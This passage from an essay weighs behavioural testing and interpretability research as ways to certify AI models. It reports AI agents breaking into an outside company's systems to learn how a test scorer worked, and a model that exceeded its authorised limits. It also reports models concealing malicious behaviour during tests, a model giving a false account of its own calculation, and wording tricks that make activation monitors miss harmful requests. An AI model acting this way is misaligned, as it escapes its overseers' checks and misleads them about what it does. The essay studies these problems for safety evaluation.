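One way around the problem is to make tests and work identical. Carlsmith describes a limiting case in which overseers check a small random sample of an AI's ordinary tasks, so the AI can't tell which tasks they will check. This should work well for common kinds of misconduct. It helps less with rare, disastrous acts, which may happen in a task that nobody checks, and it can't replace an exam that a model must pass before it starts work.

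### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior and reasoning. It concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

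Any teacher would recognize that motive, so the incident supports Carlsmith's observation that misbehavior so far has mostly served understandable goals. Yudkowsky and Soares could also cite it, because a drive to find out what produces high scores would fit training that rewards them and cause trouble elsewhere. The strength of the motive is less familiar. Plenty of students would like to know how examiners mark, but very few would break into an outside company to find out, so an examiner who understood the wish would still have underestimated the risk.

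In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do. Behavioral testing worked in this case, because an examiner can act on misconduct she has seen without a theory of the candidate's psychology. The result also suggests that this model either failed to recognize some of the tests or misbehaved despite recognizing them, but it gives little reassurance about a model that passes.

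### What a human-like account predicts

"Human-like" can mean that a model resembles a person or that it resembles a character in a text, and an examiner would expect different things in each case.

| Observation | Expected of a person? | Expected of a character? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on secretly flawed code leads to hostility toward humans | No | Yes, if the character is a villain |
| Flawed code presented as educational has no such effect | Yes | Yes |
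| Conduct is worse when the model sees no sign of a test | Yes, within limits | Yes |
| 200 harmless examples restore good conduct | No | Yes |
| Bad advice does less damage when written as computer code | No | Not clearly |
| The model contradicts itself about 3 + 5 | No | No |

The character account does better, but people fitted it to several of these observations after the fact, and its success comes partly from how researchers score their experiments. Wang and colleagues classed absurd or satirical answers as incoherent and had the model answer again. Li and colleagues started with 2,000 questions and kept the 822 that drew an evil answer from a model told to be evil. Another model then rated how evil each answer was. Both choices make sense for studying malice, but if fine-tuning had also made a model odd in ways nobody would call evil, these methods would have missed most of it.

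Carlsmith's observation about recognizable goals has a similar weakness. Testers write scenarios about blackmail and shutdown because those are the kinds of misconduct people think of. Companies investigate break-ins, but they probably wouldn't investigate a model's slight, pointless preference for one supplier over another. A strange drive could therefore be common and still go unreported if it has caused only small oddities so far.

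The rates of 20% on the chosen questions and 6% on the others suggest that selection also makes misconduct look more frequent than it is. Researchers can correct this by fixing their questions in advance and reporting the models that didn't misbehave, as Schreiber and Goldstein did. The bias toward familiar kinds of misconduct is harder to remove, because nobody can write a scoring rule for behavior they haven't imagined. Developers could help by publishing random samples of what their models do, including the answers that scoring rules discard, so that outsiders could look for patterns nobody had thought to score.

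## What human-like representations inside networks would show

No licensing board can look inside a candidate's head. Developers can record every number inside a network while it answers a question, then ask again with some of the numbers changed. If they found that a network represents patients, drugs and promises much as people do, an examiner might be able to use what she knows about people to extrapolate from a short test. She should make four demands of such evidence:

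1. Resemblance: the network's representations group and separate things roughly as people's do.
2. Use: the network acts on those representations, so changing them changes what it does.
3. Prediction: someone who knows the representations can predict the network's behavior in untested cases, and do it better than from test scores alone.
4. Persistence: all this still holds when somebody pushes the network to misbehave, or when developers train it further.

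Suppose a medical model has an internal pattern for "the patient is a child". The pattern resembles a human concept, but the model might ignore it when working out a dose. It might use the pattern in exam questions but not when reading a nurse's shorthand, so nobody could predict its doses on the ward. Or it might give the right doses until an update, or until a parent insists on the adult dose.

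### Comparing similarities instead of neurons

Representational similarity analysis compares a brain and a network by which things each system treats as alike. It doesn't require matching the brain's cells to the network's numbers one by one, which nobody can do.

Suppose that people rate how similar each pair of pictures is, from 0 to 10, for pictures of a lizard, a dog and a fern. A tiny network represents each picture as two numbers: (3, 1) for the lizard, (0, 2) for the dog and (4, 0) for the fern. We calculate the network's similarity for a pair by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. For the lizard and the fern, that is 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 12.

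| Pair | People's rating | Network | Network after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Lizard and fern | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Dog and fern | 1 | 0 | 0 |

People and the network agree that the dog and the fern are least alike, but the network puts the lizard with the fern. A rank correlation measures the agreement. With n pairs it is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's rank for people and its rank for the network. Two of the three pairs are one rank out, so the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. If retraining changes the lists to (1, 3), (0, 4) and (3, 0), the network ranks the pairs as people do and the correlation is 1.

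The numbers are invented, but real networks make this mistake. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar texture, color or background.

Three pairs are far too few for a real study, since random numbers would produce the human order one time in six. Many researchers use a set of 1,854 everyday objects, which gives about 1.7 million pairs. The method also ignores what the network does next, and more data doesn't fix that. If you swap the two numbers in all three lists, every similarity stays the same, but a later layer that treated a high second number as the sign of an animal would now classify the fern as an animal. Two systems can therefore have similar geometry and use it in quite different ways.

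### Object concepts in people and networks

Researchers often measure perceived similarity by showing someone three objects and asking which is the odd one out. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave each of two models about 4.7 million such questions, which people had already answered. ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. From each set of answers, the researchers calculated 66 dimensions, scales such as "animal-related" or "food-related" that together predict which objects are judged similar.

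Du and colleagues count 38 of the 66 dimensions as shared by people and both models, but they accept any correlation above 0.2 as a match. With a threshold of 0.4, 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's have a human counterpart. Neither model had a dimension for red, which people sometimes used to make their choice.

The team also compared these dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs. On one measure, ChatGPT's dimensions matched brain activity about 60% as well as the human ones did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. On another, the figures were about 90% and nearly 100%, so the size of the gap depends a lot on the measure.

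However, the researchers inferred these representations from the models' answers, because outsiders can't look inside ChatGPT or Gemini. They checked the approach on an open model, Qwen2-VL. The similarities implied by its answers correlated at only 0.38 with the similarities in its internal activity. Its answers correlated at 0.70 with people's judgments, but its internal activity correlated at only 0.42. Some of the mismatch may be because they recorded the part of the model that processes pictures rather than the part that composes the answer. Still, an examiner who saw only the answers would have overestimated how human that activity was.

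*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) starts from the internal activity of VGG-16, an older network that sorts photographs into categories. The similarities between objects in that activity correlated at 0.55 with the similarities people judged them to have. People mostly grouped objects by what they are, while the network relied much more on how they look.

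A direct comparison with people's dimensions showed that the network's dimensions did not always match their labels. Some animals scored very low on the network's "animal" dimension, while cages and wire mesh scored high, perhaps because photographs of animals often contain them. Standard checks had suggested that the labels were accurate. For example, when the researchers generated new pictures to score as high as possible on a dimension, the pictures usually fitted its label.

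In a sizable share of cases, the network and people picked the same odd one out using different dimensions. If the answers are right, this difference doesn't matter for photographs like the ones in the test, but it can matter for others. A network that partly recognizes animals by their cages may fail on an animal in a living room, and nobody could predict that failure from its correct answers about zoo photographs alone.

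Compared with people, VGG-16 relied more on appearance, while ChatGPT and Gemini relied more on meaning, so an examiner can't correct for these differences with one general rule about networks. Text-only training also seems to make models miss the features of concepts that depend on the senses and movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found this gap in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, which compared models with people on about 4,442 words. A medical model could therefore represent appendicitis well as a diagnosis but poorly as something a doctor feels with her hands.

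### Whether capable networks converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on one statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data, or whether they process text or images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it were true, and human brains had arrived at the same representation, each new generation of models should resemble people more.

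Some of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks wider or deeper can raise their similarity scores even if they haven't become more alike. They correct for this by shuffling the data, so that one network's activity for a dog is paired with the other's activity for a bridge. Any similarity that remains after shuffling comes from the method. For example, a hypothetical score of 0.60 would be impressive if shuffled data scored 0.05, but nearly worthless if they scored 0.58.

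After this correction, most of the overall convergence disappeared. The networks' representations still matched in which items were closest to a given item, but not in how close they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that this contrast is hard to interpret because the measures behind it differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

Agreement about neighbors might help an examiner with a new drug that closely resembles familiar ones. It helps less with a patient unlike any in the training data, because even the nearest neighbor may be far away. Networks that agree with one another also may not agree with people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that the size of a vision network had essentially no effect on how well it matched human judgments, while its training data and objective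 had much larger effects. The hypothesis gives some reason to expect shared concepts of things in the world, such as dogs and kidneys, but much less reason to expect that a network will care about a patient whose kidneys are failing.

### A network that predicts people

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model, Centaur, to predict what a participant in a psychology experiment will choose next. They trained it on text records of more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Even its critics, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report that it predicted choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. It also worked for participants and tasks that were not in its training data.

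*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues against concluding that Centaur thinks as people do, because Centaur would probably model any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not they came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related point that comparing outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't.

The Centaur team analyzed an experiment in which people chose between two products based on four experts' ratings. The team wrote a short formula, a weighted average of two rules of thumb, that fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did. The formula and Centaur, a large language model, can hardly work in the same way, so at least one of them predicts people's choices without working the way people do.

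Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed information from four experiments that Centaur had predicted especially well. Without the task instructions, Centaur still outperformed the specialized cognitive models on all four. On two, it outperformed them even when given only the participant's earlier key presses. Liu and Ding then replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, and Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the cognitive models did. They conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices, and doesn't really understand the instructions.

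The result with key presses alone is good evidence that habit explains much of Centaur's success on those two tasks. The result with the misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the input still included the participant's earlier choices. If those were not all J, the participant was evidently ignoring the instruction, and a good predictor should give it little weight. Centaur also predicted people significantly better with the original instructions, so it made some use of context.

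Other critics, in an article in Science (2025), point out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and react faster than they can. This matters for certification because a system with such a memory could have memorized answers that a doctor would have to work out.

Centaur is a network that predicts people, while an examiner wants to use her knowledge of people to predict a network. A network could predict people very accurately without sharing their motives, just as a detective can predict a burglar's next move without wanting to steal.

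### Making a vision network more human

A correlation between human-like representations and better generalization also doesn't show that one causes the other, since good training may produce both. Muttenthaler's team at Google DeepMind and several universities therefore changed the representations and measured the effect.

The researchers began with people's answers to odd-one-out questions. They adjusted the representations of a strong vision network, the teacher, until the similarities between them predicted both people's answers and how uncertain people were. The adjustment was linear, x′ = Wx + b, where x is the network's list of numbers for a picture and the researchers fitted W and b. The teacher then chose the same odd one out as people 61.7% of the time. Because people disagree with one another, even a perfect model could have reached only about 66.7%.

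The researchers then had the teacher answer odd-one-out questions about a much larger collection of photographs, and trained student networks to reproduce its similarity judgments. The training penalized large changes to each student's original weights.

The retrained networks were tested against new judgments from 473 people. On questions that compared very different things, such as an animal, a vehicle and a plant, the original networks agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time, the retrained networks 66% to 69%, and individual people 62%. The retrained networks therefore matched the majority more often than individual people did, which is a little different from becoming like a person.

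The retrained networks were also less certain on questions that people took longer to answer. The correlation was about 0.5 for comparisons of very different things, up from less than 0.2. This is useful to an examiner, who wants a candidate to hesitate over cases she finds hard.

Greater ability did not by itself make a model's representations human-like. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest general models of 2025, did about as well on the same questions as the better vision networks had before retraining, and substantially worse than the retrained ones.

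The most important results are on tasks that had nothing to do with similarity:

| Test | What it requires | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One example per category | Recognizing a category after seeing a single labeled picture | Better in 32 of 40 comparisons |
| New subgroups | Recognizing a category from kinds of example missing from the training pictures | Better for every type of network |
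| Unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify | Resisting misleading cues | Up to 9.5 percentage points better |

This study comes closer than the others to directly testing whether shared representations restore extrapolation. The researchers deliberately changed how closely the networks' representations resembled human ones, and the networks then did better under conditions that differed from their training. The test with new subgroups is a small version of the examiner's problem, like examining a doctor on some kinds of patient and then sending her others.

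Retraining can make a network more accurate without making its exam score a better guide to its performance at work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network scores 90% in the exam and 60% at work, and that retraining raises these to 93% and 70%. The network has improved, but an examiner who sees only the 93% still can't tell that it will score 70% at work. She would want to know whether exam scores predict work scores more closely after retraining, and whether people would also make the remaining errors.

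Some of the improvement may also have come from the teacher, a strong network from which the students may have learned useful things unrelated to human judgment. Muttenthaler and colleagues do have evidence that the human part mattered for similarity. Where a retrained network disagreed with an unaligned one, every participant sided more often with the retrained one. They also warn that people's judgments contain flaws and contradictions, so a perfect match may not be desirable. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the study as a step toward more trustworthy AI, which seems fair, though the study concerned pictures and no network in it had a motive to behave badly.

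### Changing the activity inside a model

A network may contain a human-like representation without ever using it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the representation and observe the effect on the output. A language model keeps a list of thousands of numbers for each word or part of a word it processes, and every layer updates that list. A concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Researchers can add the pattern (h + αv, where h is the list, v the pattern and α the strength), remove it, or replace it with another. If the output changes in the way expected for that concept, and an unrelated change of the same size has little effect, the model was probably using the representation.

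Work of this kind can contradict a model's own account of what it does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One estimates the total from something near 36 and something near 60, and ends up around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

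The model had learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, and to do sums by whatever method produced right answers. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the calculation, so a mismatch need not mean the model was hiding anything.

People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings but never mentioned its position when explaining their choice. But a person who says she carried the 1 in a written sum almost certainly did, which is why teachers ask to see the working. The method also affects which errors to expect. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, while a bad estimate of the total could produce either 85 or 105. An examiner who believed the model's explanation would have no reason to check for 105.

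Other researchers have looked for directions that correspond to character. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues told two small open models either to be evil or not to be, recorded their activity while they answered the same questions, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting direction to the models' activity made their answers more evil. The procedure also worked for flattery and making up facts.

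These directions meet the demand for use and partly meet the demand for prediction. The team fine-tuned the models on various kinds of flawed data and measured how far this shifted the models' activity along each direction. The shift correlated with how strongly the models then showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. An examiner could use such a measurement as an early warning, but she has to think of a trait before she can look for its direction. The team also found the direction for evil by asking a model to act evil, so activity along it may not change in a model that cheats its customers politely.

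### Words a model is ready to say

A newer method doesn't require researchers to pick a trait in advance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for patterns that make a model more ready to say a particular word, either now or later. For each layer they calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

over a thousand prompts and all later positions in the text. J describes how a small change in that layer usually changes the final layer, which the model converts into a score for every word. Applying J to the activity at any moment gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, including ones that it never does say. The average matters because it removes effects that belong to only one context.

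The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the list. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby". In another experiment, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it copied the word "crookedly", the list showed "nine" in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. A person would also square 3 and then subtract 2, whereas Haiku did not add numbers the way a person would.

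The patterns account for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the model's representation of a typical concept, but they influence its answers more than the rest does. When the researchers swapped only that part for the corresponding part of another concept, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to a global workspace, a theory in which the brain makes a small selection of its information available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They don't claim that the model is built like a brain, and it lacks, for example, the loops through which a brain's workspace sends signals back. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the study was still changing in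 early June, partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but the developer was studying its own model and still chose what to examine.

The most useful finding for certification came from tests, during which the list sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional." When the researchers suppressed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behavior that it had otherwise concealed. An examiner could therefore test a model with such representations suppressed. The altered model differs slightly from the one that will be deployed, so she would also need to check that suppressing unrelated representations doesn't produce the same misconduct.

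### Finding only what has a name

All these methods favor representations that people have words for. The list of sayable words does so by design, and its basic form covers only concepts the model can express in a single unit of text. The list would probably have shown little of Haiku's estimate of "something near 60".

The object studies have a milder version of the problem. Both teams calculated a small number of dimensions, allowed no negative values, and pushed most values to zero, partly to make the results easier to interpret. Du and colleagues could clearly describe 60 of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions with one label each, but their method was designed to find describable dimensions, so a high count was likely.

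A model can also use something without representing it in a form it can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. It supplied one, but "adjective" appeared among the words it was ready to output only when they asked what part of speech would come next. A bad habit can presumably also operate without the model representing it in words.

Researchers can partly address this by measuring how much they are missing, and the figure of 6% to 7% is one such measurement. They can also train a simple statistical program to predict a model's behavior from all of its internal activity, whether or not it has been named. If the named representations predict new behavior almost as well as this program, they leave out little of importance. If they do much worse, the difference shows roughly how much they leave out, although researchers still wouldn't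 know what it was.

### Pressure and further training

A model's resemblance to human brain activity can survive some further training. The Centaur team fine-tuned their model on psychology experiments, then compared its activity with brain scans of five people reading unrelated sentences. The match was very slightly better than before the fine-tuning.

Character seems less stable. Chen's results show that fine-tuning on flawed data can move a model far along the direction for evil, as expected from emergent misalignment. Ordinary training also changes what a model is ready to say. Gurnee and colleagues found that after Claude was trained as an assistant, words expressing empathy or concern about safety appeared inside the model while it was still reading the user's message. An examiner would therefore have had to repeat any inspection made before that training.

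Monitors that read a model's internal activity are less reliable when someone deliberately tries to fool them. Luke Bailey and colleagues (2024) tested monitors designed to detect harmful requests. By adjusting the wording of the requests, they could often reduce the share a monitor caught from 100% to zero, while the model still complied about 90% of the time. So a model can do something harmful while a particular monitor classifies its activity as harmless, much as an adversarial example looks harmless to a person. But when the model had to write database queries, disguising its activity made it worse at the task.

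Developers could apply the same kind of pressure by accident. Training a model until a monitor stops reporting bad intentions might remove the intentions, or it might only change how the model represents them, so that the monitor misses them. A medical board has a similar problem when a doctor takes a professionalism course and learns what to say, but it doesn't have to worry that the course changed how her mind represents her intentions.

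### Human concepts and human motives

Even if a system's concepts perfectly matched human concepts, an examiner couldn't be sure how it would behave, because, as Carlsmith concedes, a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. When Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to write malicious code, the words it was ready to say included "secretly" and "trick", which are human concepts that the model was using to do harm.

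This objection is correct, but human concepts still help the examiner. If a model represents its plan as a trick, she may recognize the plan when she sees the word "trick", and she can guess what else a trickster would do. She would be much worse off if the plan matched no human concept.

Representations might also reveal motives more directly. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior in uninterrupted conversations improved, even though they had not trained that behavior. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared among those the model was ready to output, and suppressing these representations largely reversed the improvement. The representations therefore affected what the model did. We can't say the same of the conscientiousness scores that models give themselves on questionnaires.

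The experiment shows that the model acts on a representation of honesty in contexts the researchers chose, but it is still unclear how far this extends. People act on a concern for honesty in situations nobody trained them for, partly because dishonesty makes them feel guilty or afraid of being caught. An examiner would want to know whether the model still acts on its representation of honesty in new situations where honesty puts it at a disadvantage. She could test this by using only the model's internal activity to predict in which of several hundred new situations it will lie, and then comparing her predictions with what it does.
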